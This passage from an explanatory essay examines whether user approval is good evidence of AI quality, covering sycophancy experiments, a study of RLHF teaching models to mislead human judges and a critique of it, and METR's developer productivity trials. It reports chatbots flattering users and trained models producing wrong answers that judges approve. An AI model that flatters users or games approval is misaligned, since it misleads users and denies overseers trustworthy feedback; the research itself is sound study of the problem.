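Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, to find out how flattery affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, which had judged that person to be in the wrong every time. In one dispute, a man spending Christmas at his brother's home tells his parents that his wife is pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and spends the rest of Christmas in tears. Participants read a reply that either agreed with Reddit or said the person had done nothing wrong.

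In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified, and to be polite and empathic in both cases. The table shows how participants who got the flattering version differed from the others, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
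|---|---|---|
| **Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply (804 people)** | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| **Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author (801 people)** | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| **Live chat about a real conflict (800 people)** | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People who received flattering replies felt 25% to 62% more in the right, in relative terms, and were 10% to 28% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

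Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering model 6% to 9% more in the first and third experiments, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. If Reddit was right about the four disputes, every flattering reply in the first two experiments was wrong and every critical one was right, so a high rating was weak evidence that the reply was wrong.

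The live chats can't support that conclusion, because nobody outside the conflict judged who was right. According to the preprint, the researchers deliberately chose situations in which either side might have a case. Some participants who felt more in the right afterward may have been right. But participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the one-point difference between the groups can't be due to the merits of their cases.

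In the second experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they were told an AI had written it, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much.

Cheng and colleagues didn't compare the flattering and critical versions with a neutral one, because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. So the differences could come from flattery making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both.

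### What people liked about the flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot in a later set of experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They used the same version of GPT-4o as Cheng and her co-authors. Because it tended to flatter users by default, they added a second step to remove any affirming language from the neutral version's replies.

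In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the flattering or the neutral chatbot. They rated the flattering one higher for emotional support, making them feel validated and giving them confidence about what to do next, but not significantly higher for practical advice or new perspectives. In another experiment, 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

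These people could tell good company from good advice when the researchers asked about each separately. A thumbs-up combines the two, so a developer who reads it as a sign of good advice is confusing them, even though the user may not have.

In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral one did. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so this doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, but it suggests that the critical replies may account for part of the effect in those experiments.

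### Immediate and later satisfaction

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction assumes that people eventually tire of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a similar assumption with 1,364 people. Participants given a chatbot talked with it 12 times over three weeks, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user might be acting unwisely and uncritical support could do harm.

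Throughout the three weeks, users of the flattering chatbot felt better and more understood after each session than users of the neutral version. They also found the conversation more helpful and were more willing to act on the advice. They felt increasingly understood over time, although the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, and they became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family.

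Users of the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure in advance as exploratory. They found no significant difference in time spent with others or in intellectual humility.

If the result holds up, a developer would not have found the problem by asking users later whether they still liked the chatbot, or by counting how often they came back. The developer would also have had to ask about other parts of users' lives. Three weeks is a short time, though, and people might tire of flattery after a year.

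The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment by Sun and Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Participants could often sense when a chatbot was trying too hard to please them. Training on approval may therefore remove the clumsy flattery that users dislike and leave the kind they don't notice.

### Interested and disinterested judges

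A sceptic could object that the case against users' approval also relies on approval. Cheng and her co-authors call the posters wrong because a crowd on Reddit did, and they took the top-voted comment as the crowd's verdict. This replaces one group's approval with another's, so the argument needs a reason to trust the second group more.

One reason is that the poster has a stake in the verdict and the crowd doesn't. Suppose the man who announced the pregnancy and his brother's wife each ask a flattering chatbot whether he did anything wrong. It tells him that he didn't and tells her that he did. Both approve of their answers, but the answers contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. A stranger who read both could not consistently approve of both. If people always approved of verdicts in their own favour, then in disputes like this they would approve of wrong verdicts as often as correct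 ones, and their approval would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

The Reddit users had also heard only the poster's side, which he presumably told in a way that favoured him. When strangers decide someone was wrong based on his own account, he can't easily blame their judgment on a biased story.

Reddit users have no stake in the dispute, so their verdict is better evidence than the poster's satisfaction, but it can still be wrong. They may not share the family's customs, and they can see one another's votes, which may influence them as displayed ratings influenced film viewers. Cheng and colleagues concede that the forum may have its own norms and biases, though their results held when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead.

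People also find it hard to correct for their own stake. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports on three experiments in which people discussed subjects such as gun control with chatbots, and saw the flattering ones as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues found that participants in the live chats and imagined disputes called the AI objective or unbiased about as often when it had flattered them (7% of written comments) as when it had criticised them (8%).

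Developers could have someone other than the user rate the answers. John Schulman, an AI researcher whom Lambert quotes, thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. A separate rater has no stake in the user's quarrel. But experiments that compared ratings with an answer key have found that such raters can still approve wrong answers they can't check.

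Another approach is to hide the user's opinion from the model. According to Fortune (2026), a working paper from the UK's AI Security Institute shows that a chatbot is less likely to be sycophantic if it first rephrases the user's statement as a question. "I was right to tell my parents" might become "Was it right to tell them?"

### If comfort was what they wanted

Users can reasonably reply that someone who tells a chatbot about a family quarrel may want comfort more than a judgment about who was right. If so, the answer is good if it comforts them, just as a song recommendation is good if the listener likes it, and criticizing the answer's accuracy applies the wrong standard.

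The people in the choice experiment seem to have had something like this in mind, since they picked the flattering chatbot for its understanding. But when Ibrahim and colleagues asked a separate group of 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem, those who imagined talking to an AI cared much less about emotional support and validation than those who imagined talking to someone close. The two groups valued practical advice about equally. A developer therefore can't assume that people come to a chatbot for comfort, even though they may enjoy getting it.

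Comfort also doesn't require telling people that they were right. A chatbot can sympathise with the man whose happy news ended in tears and still tell him that he picked a bad moment. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a friendly tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

The reply is strongest when nobody else is affected. If the man only wanted cheering up, he is the best judge of whether the chatbot succeeded. But his feeling better doesn't show whether he owes his brother's wife an apology.

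## Wrong answers that human judges accepted

A judge with no stake in an answer can fail to notice that it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens before and after training a model on human feedback. They used questions with known answers, so they could count approvals and correct answers separately.

### Two tasks with an answer key

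In one task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,700 words. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. In the other task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

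Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading task, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The researchers had dropped applicants who did badly in a practice round, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. Judges had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts. Each task had 250 questions, and the judges didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

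The models were trained in three set-ups. For the reading task, one set-up used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers to this kind of question, and another used a more general reward model trained on votes from a website where people compare chatbots. For programs, the model was rewarded when its code passed the two easiest tests, because judges in a pilot study had typically relied on two or three simple tests.

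After training, the share of the model's answers that judges approved rose by 6.0 percentage points with the specialised reward model, 9.4 with the general one, and 14.3 for programs. The share of correct answers barely changed. Anyone who tracked only approval would have concluded that the model had improved in all three cases.

The trained model's wrong answers were harder to spot because they contained fewer of the obvious flaws that had exposed the earlier ones. The judges had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

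### A ceiling on what approval is worth

Since nobody can approve of more than 100% of correct answers, the likelihood ratio of an approval can never exceed 1 divided by the false approval rate. Wen and colleagues measured that rate, so the ceiling follows from their figures:

| | False approval rate, before and after training | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest probability that an approved answer is correct, from even odds |
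|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading, specialised reward model** | 41.0% → 65.1% | 2.44 → 1.54 | 71% → 61% |
| **Reading, general reward model** | 46.7% → 70.2% | 2.14 → 1.42 | 68% → 59% |
| **Programs** | 29.6% → 47.9% | 3.38 → 2.09 | 77% → 68% |

The true ratios must have been lower, because judges also rejected some correct answers. With the general reward model, about half of the answers were correct after training and 48.2% of the judges' verdicts were wrong, so judges approved of correct answers only about four percentage points more often than wrong ones. With the specialised reward model, 58.5% of verdicts were wrong, which is worse than chance. If half of those answers were correct too, the judges approved of wrong answers more often than correct ones. The scoring somewhat overstates the judges' errors, since a judge who was unsure about a correct answer counted as mistaken.

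The false approval rates come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each set-up. Using the same questions both times keeps the comparison fair. But questions that the model got wrong twice may also be unusually hard for people, so the rate across all wrong answers could be lower.

More judges would not have helped much. Among the people who judged programs, one person's verdict correlated with another's at 0.63, but with actual correctness at only 0.49. If they had made their mistakes independently, their verdicts would have correlated with each other at about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). The judges must have made many of the same mistakes, and a majority vote would have repeated them.

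The models in the experiment were small and are now old. A current model would answer more of these questions correctly, so a larger share of its approved answers would be correct too, but the judges' approval would add little to that accuracy. If 95% of a model's answers are correct, an approval with a likelihood ratio of 1.54 raises the probability that a given answer is correct only from 95% to about 97%.

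### Goodhart's law

Wen and colleagues present their result as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

The earlier example shows how this can happen to approval. Users approved of polished answers, and their approval had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 because correct answers were more often polished than wrong ones. Suppose a developer then trains the model to earn approval, and it learns to polish every answer. The users judge as they did before, but right and wrong answers are now equally polished, so they approve of all of them and the ratio falls to 1.

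A check on the judges can therefore go out of date. A developer who found last year that approval closely matched an answer key can't assume that it still does after a year of training for approval. The thumbs-up signal behind OpenAI's withdrawn update was one such training target.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, but judges' approval on a subset of 160 questions rose only slightly or even fell. In the main experiment, approval had risen although correctness barely improved. False approval also increased much less than it had in that experiment. On the reading task, the training did not improve the model's explanations, which often left judges unsure.

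### The passage that the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on the experiment but came to seriously criticise it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reran the training for the reading task with the general reward model and found that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time.

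Chandna and colleagues found a likely explanation in the code, which cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the full ones. It judged that 88.6% of the cut passages in the training set, and 86.4% in the validation set, no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model therefore usually lacked the information to find the right answer. The reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage, so it could not recognise a right answer and the training could reward little more than sounding right.

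Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, which required a newer model that could read longer texts. They also changed the prompts, for instance by having the model reason before it answered. In this corrected run, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

Because they had changed several things at once, they did another run with the new model and prompts but again without the text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the text accounts for most of the improvement. But both the model and its reward model had lacked the text, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from giving it to the model and how much from giving it to the reward model.

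In the original set-up, accuracy fell somewhat as the reward rose, and Chandna and colleagues attribute this entirely to the missing text. But the run just described also lacked the text, and its accuracy did not fall, so the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove the effect. This weakens their explanation, though it supports their broader complaint that the original result was fragile.

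Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often judges would approve of the corrected model's wrong answers, which still make up 28% of its answers and might be just as persuasive. They also didn't rerun the programming task, or the reading task with the specialised reward model, even though that model had also never seen the passages. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they said they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect. They were working on an academic budget, and each run took eight powerful processors about three days.

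They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training, where developers would try to give both models the information they need. They think the reported effects are probably much too large.

In a reply included in the forum version of the critique, Wen and co-authors say that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, meant to imitate people with no time to check a long text. They add that they neither prompted the model to deceive anyone nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and that cutting texts short is common outside the richest companies. Imitating hurried judges is a reasonable aim, but the paper described its training as standard and did not mention that the reward model never saw the passage,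 so readers couldn't tell how much that might have affected the result.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes wrong answers this much more convincing, but it doesn't change what the judges did. Paid and screened readers, with the full passage in front of them, approved of 65% to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers on the questions compared. Whatever caused the problem, their approval was weak evidence that an answer was correct, and nobody could have told from the approval figures alone that anything was wrong with the training.

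*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from more ordinary training. The researchers followed two small public models through their developers' usual training stages. For one model, they examined wrong answers to school maths problems that raters had accepted without seeing an explanation. When the raters also read the model's explanation, they caught 72% of these errors before the model was trained on preferences between answers, and 60% afterwards. The raters were AI models whose verdicts agreed only moderately with people's, so this is indirect support for what Wen and colleagues found.

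### Judges who can check

The experiment and the critique are both consistent with the idea that approval follows the truth more closely when the approver can see what settles the question. Wen and colleagues' judges had the passage but only three minutes, and most adults would need about a quarter of an hour to read 3,700 words. The people who determined the correct answers were also human readers, but their advantages over the judges included more time.

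Time matters more as the material gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well written.

Knowing the subject can make up for a lack of time. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them correct, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged correctly 80% of the time, while those who said they could not solve the problem judged correctly 47% of the time, about the same as guessing.

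Zhu and colleagues found something similar with 19 undergraduates who had passed a maths and reading test. The students correctly judged AI answers to competition problems 84% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 81% when they also saw the model's explanation. With so few participants, the difference may be due to chance, but the explanation evidently added little for students who could work the problem out themselves.

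Most people who consult a chatbot are not in that position, or don't use their own judgement when they are. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one of their experiments, with 359 people, participants who consulted the AI followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was correct and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. If the advice was equally likely to be correct or wrong to begin with, knowing that someone followed it raises the probability that it was correct to only 54% (a likelihood ratio of 1.16). Rejection was more informative, because participants overrode 20.2% of wrong advice and 7.3% of correct advice. Under the same assumption, advice that someone rejected was 73% likely to be wrong.

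Shaw and Nave varied time pressure in a second experiment and incentives in a third. Both affected how well people did overall, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy, so time and motivation aren't enough if people don't use them to check the advice.

People also differ in how readily they accept answers, for reasons unrelated to the answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 70% of the AI's answers to each participant were correct, yet participants who trusted the AI more accepted more of them (correlation 0.57). A company that recruits testers who already like its product will get higher approval for the same answers.

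### Students and circuit diagrams

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 engineering undergraduates to compare chatbots' answers to ten questions about digital circuits, a subject on which they had taken or were taking a course. On the first seven questions, none of the three chatbots matched the official solution, but 68% of the students' judgements marked a wrong answer as correct.

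That figure covers at most 168 judgements (24 students and seven questions). Students saw answers from two chatbots at a time and said whether one, both or neither was correct, so someone who saw two wrong answers had two chances to approve of one. If students had approved of each wrong answer independently 43% of the time, they would have marked at least one as correct in 68% of such pairs. The false approval rate for a single answer may therefore be well below 68%.

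The scoring was also strict. Two of the seven questions asked for a circuit that divides a signal's frequency by five or by six, with some of the wiring fixed in advance. All three chatbots designed circuits that worked but ignored the wiring requirement, and the researchers counted them as wrong. A student who approved of such a design had overlooked the wiring requirement, but the circuit did work. Thota and colleagues don't report the result for the other five questions separately.

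The students knew which company's chatbot had written each answer and could choose which two to compare, so the brand may have influenced them. They had no financial incentive to judge accurately. Another AI system, Perplexity, marked the answers by comparing them with the official solutions.

The study doesn't provide enough data to calculate a likelihood ratio, because students saw no correct answers to the first seven questions. All three chatbots answered the last two questions correctly, and students rated those answers highly, but the text reports no approval rate for them. Still, many of these students accepted answers that contradicted the diagram in front of them, although they were better prepared than most people who ask a chatbot about circuits. Checking an answer against such a diagram means following the signals through it step by step, which is much more work than reading a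 fluent explanation.

### Explanations and evidence

Chatbots often supply explanations that are supposed to help people check their answers. Palod and colleagues tested several kinds, with 25 people in each group. The likelihood ratios below follow from their approval rates:

| Shown with the answer | Approved when correct | Approved when wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
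| **An argument that the answer is right** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| **A summary of the model's reasoning** | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| **The model's full reasoning** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| **Arguments for and against the answer** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures are less clear-cut. The ratio of the approval rate for right answers to the rate for wrong ones was higher with every kind of explanation than with none, and people who saw the full reasoning judged as accurately overall as those who saw both sides. Each approval rate for wrong answers rests on only about 100 verdicts, so even the drop from 54% to 47% could be due to chance. The figures show more clearly that none of the explanations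 helped much. Even at the best ratio, 1.44, approval raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to only 59%.

Participants judged the value of the explanations poorly. They found the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases, more often than any other explanation, although it came with the highest false approval rate.

A one-sided argument supports an answer without giving the reader an independent way to check it. Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting explanations in a clearer or more professional style did not consistently help their AI raters spot errors. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim in the explanation and mark the doubtful ones. Across three models and two sets of questions, this raised the raters' accuracy by about 3 to 9 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers. The improvement depends on the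 stronger model checking the claims correctly.

People can also look up answers if they know which ones need checking. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants could check an AI's answers online. Without any indication of the AI's uncertainty, they checked correct and wrong answers about equally often. When a display showed the uncertainty of the whole answer, 51% reported searching the internet if the answer was wrong, compared with 40% if it was correct. The difference was modest, and about half of the wrong answers still went without a search.

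## Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

The judges in the previous experiments could at least look at the answers they were marking. A programmer who says that AI saved her half an hour did the task only once, with AI, so she has to estimate how long it would have taken without it.

Between February and June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial to estimate how long programmers' tasks would have taken without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 experienced developers who completed 246 tasks in their own projects.

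### The trial of early 2025

The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. In most cases, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time. They were free to ignore the AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

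Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as a change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A minus sign means a task took less time, so −50% would be half the time and +100% twice the time. The table applies the trial's results to a task that takes one hour without AI.

| | Change in time | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers' forecast** | −24% | 46 |
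| **Developers' estimate afterwards** | −20% | 48 |
| **Measured result** | +19% | 71 |

After the trial, the developers believed that AI had saved them 12 minutes on such a task, when it had added about 11. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and machine learning specialists predicted 38%, which would have brought the task down to 37 minutes.

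The confidence interval for the measured result runs from +2% to +39%, or times of 61 to 83 minutes, so the slowdown may have been slight. It is more certain that the developers were wrong, because their estimate of 48 minutes was 13 minutes too low even at the bottom of the interval.

The measured times also came from the developers, who logged how long they spent on each task. But logging a task's duration is much easier than estimating how much AI changed it. As a check, Becker and colleagues repeated the calculation using the lengths of the screen recordings and found a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' logs of the same tasks.

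The developers were better at comparing tasks with one another. Their forecasts of how long a task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. On tasks where they expected AI to save a third of the time or more, it did not slow them down, and the slowdown was largest where they expected the least help. These subgroups are small, but they suggest the developers had some idea where AI was most useful. Their forecasts could have helped someone choose which tasks to give to the AI, but would have misled anyone deciding whether it saved time overall.

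### Why slower work may feel faster

To see how developers spent their time, METR's staff and paid helpers labelled their activity in screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. In the 74 usable recordings, developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen.

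This suggests one reason for the mistake. Writing code takes noticeable effort, and an AI that produces a page of it in seconds removes that effort. The time AI adds comes in smaller, more scattered pieces. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of the time and waiting took 4%, which would be about six and three minutes of a 71-minute task. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they also spent time on code they never used. One lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and starting again without it.

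If people judge how long something took partly by how hard it was, easier work will seem quicker. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another hadn't really thought about some of the problems. A third noticed no difference in effort. Becker and colleagues consider the evidence for this explanation unclear, and the trial did not test why developers wrongly thought AI had made them faster.

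AI can also create work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer rose several times faster. A developer who counts only her own hours would miss the extra reviewing. That omission probably explains little of the error in METR's trial, which measured only the developer's own time.

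### Liking the tool and believing that it saves time

After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues think it unlikely that they did so only because they misjudged their speed. A developer may reasonably prefer easier work to faster work, especially on a volunteer project, and then the tool is a good choice for her simply because she likes working with it. An employer who buys it to save hours needs evidence beyond the fact that developers like it.

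The exit survey asked the developers how much AI had decreased or increased the time they took, so their estimate of 20% was a claim about time rather than a rating of satisfaction. On average, they got the direction wrong.

*Beyond the Commit* (2026) describes a company-wide survey in which developers were highly satisfied with their AI assistants but reported only modest time savings. Chatbot users similarly found flattery comforting but no more useful. These differences are a reason to ask about satisfaction and practical benefit separately. The reported time savings may still be inaccurate, since METR's developers were also asked about time alone and misjudged it.

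### A second trial with missing tasks

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the new trial's results. The table shows the results of both trials, again for a task that takes an hour without AI.

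| | Change in time | Confidence interval | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First trial, 16 developers** | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 |
| **Second trial, 10 returning developers** | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 |
| **Second trial, 47 new developers** | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 |

Both groups in the second trial appear to have worked faster with AI, though both intervals include zero. The announcement describes the result for returning developers as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* describes that group's estimate as essentially unchanged, although it had moved from 19% more time to 18% less. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects posts that overstated the result by citing the second trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

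The main problem was that developers had grown reluctant to work without AI. METR (2026) reports that more of them declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without it. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

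Withholding tasks from the trial can hide a benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI makes no difference to six and halves the time for the other four, so it reduces the total from ten hours to eight. If he withholds those four, the trial will measure no time saved.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is. Time had also become harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself) was running. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

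The users' approval of AI had therefore begun to make that approval harder to test, because developers who are convinced they can't do without a tool are less likely to agree to work without it for comparison. Large voluntary samples have selection problems too, but here the missing people were those who expected the most benefit from AI, and the missing tasks were those where they expected it to help most.

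### What refusing to work without AI shows

METR concluded in February 2026 that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, and that the estimates from the second trial likely understated the benefit. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

The claim that the estimates are too low assumes that developers withheld the tasks where AI actually helps most. The first trial gives some support for this, since its developers had a rough idea of where AI was more useful. But METR's view that participants had become faster also relied on conversations with them, and a year earlier such conversations would have led to the wrong conclusion. The measured results also moved toward a speedup, which gives METR's view some independent support.

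The refusals are weaker evidence of a speedup than they look. People may refuse to give up AI because it saves them hours, or because they find working without it tedious. One developer from the first trial was torn about joining the second, explaining, "I really like using AI!" Most developers in the first trial had kept using Cursor even though it had slowed them down on average.

### Later surveys and measurements

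Nobody seems to have repeated the first trial's direct comparison. In May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had collected both self-reports and measurements of the same quantity from the same people doing real work. Later studies have mostly collected only one of the two.

In *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard they hardly need.

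Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way. They were different people from the trial's participants and did different work, so they may have been right. METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, but it also considers that they may have overcorrected.

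Counting output avoids asking people how fast they feel, but more output is not necessarily more useful work. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else has sped up, the productivity gain is the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times, under a standard economic model. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. This is lower because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, some of the code is barely useful, and people may write more of it for fun. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code, a rough figure from the first trial, the gain falls to about 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

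Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. According to The Decoder, the median answer in a March 2026 survey of 130 employees was that AI had quadrupled their output, and the company thinks the true number is somewhat lower. If Kwa is roughly right, these employees overestimated a real benefit, whereas the developers in early 2025 had reported one that didn't exist.

A newer randomised trial shows how comparisons between users and non-users can mislead. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't. But when the company gave 400 non-adopters free access to its own agent, Claude Code, those researchers started 14% more projects than a control group over six months but did not submit or post more papers. The adopters may already have been more productive, or AI may have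 been most useful for their kind of work. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper.

Anthropic recruited people who had not yet adopted coding agents, which avoided the refusals METR had encountered but left out the enthusiasts, whose claims most need testing. Non-adopters are also becoming scarcer, since regular use among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed doubled from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026.

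### Wrong in 2025 and probably right later

A developer who says today that AI saves time is much more likely to be right than one who said so in early 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. The first trial's result applies to old tools used by people who knew their own code extremely well. Even then, Becker and colleagues thought AI might speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

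But developers said in both periods that AI made them faster. If people say this whether or not it is true, their saying it has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and believing them now requires other evidence. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, finds that the reported effects are often positive but depend on how researchers measure productivity.

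METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone worked on the same task, participants couldn't hold back tasks they dreaded doing without AI. The pilot had no group without AI, so it compares the two models but doesn't measure how much time either saves over working without one.

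## Ranking chatbots by millions of votes

METR's pilot compared two AI models by how long people took to reach the same result with each. Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots, is instead based on which of two answers people prefer. Researchers based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

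In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. A visitor types any question, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, declaring a tie or marking both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

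This design avoids two problems from earlier cases. Voters can't favour a brand, as the students who judged circuit answers could, and they don't see a score like OkCupid's that might influence their verdict. They also write their own questions, so developers can't train a model on the answers to a fixed test.

### How votes become ratings

Ranking the models by their share of wins would favour those that had met weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, which gives each chatbot a single number for its strength. A computer finds the numbers that best fit all the votes. On the usual scale, which comes from chess, the formula is:

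probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and the power of ten is about 0.56, so A should win 1 ÷ 1.56, or 64%, of the votes that pick a winner. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change the predictions.

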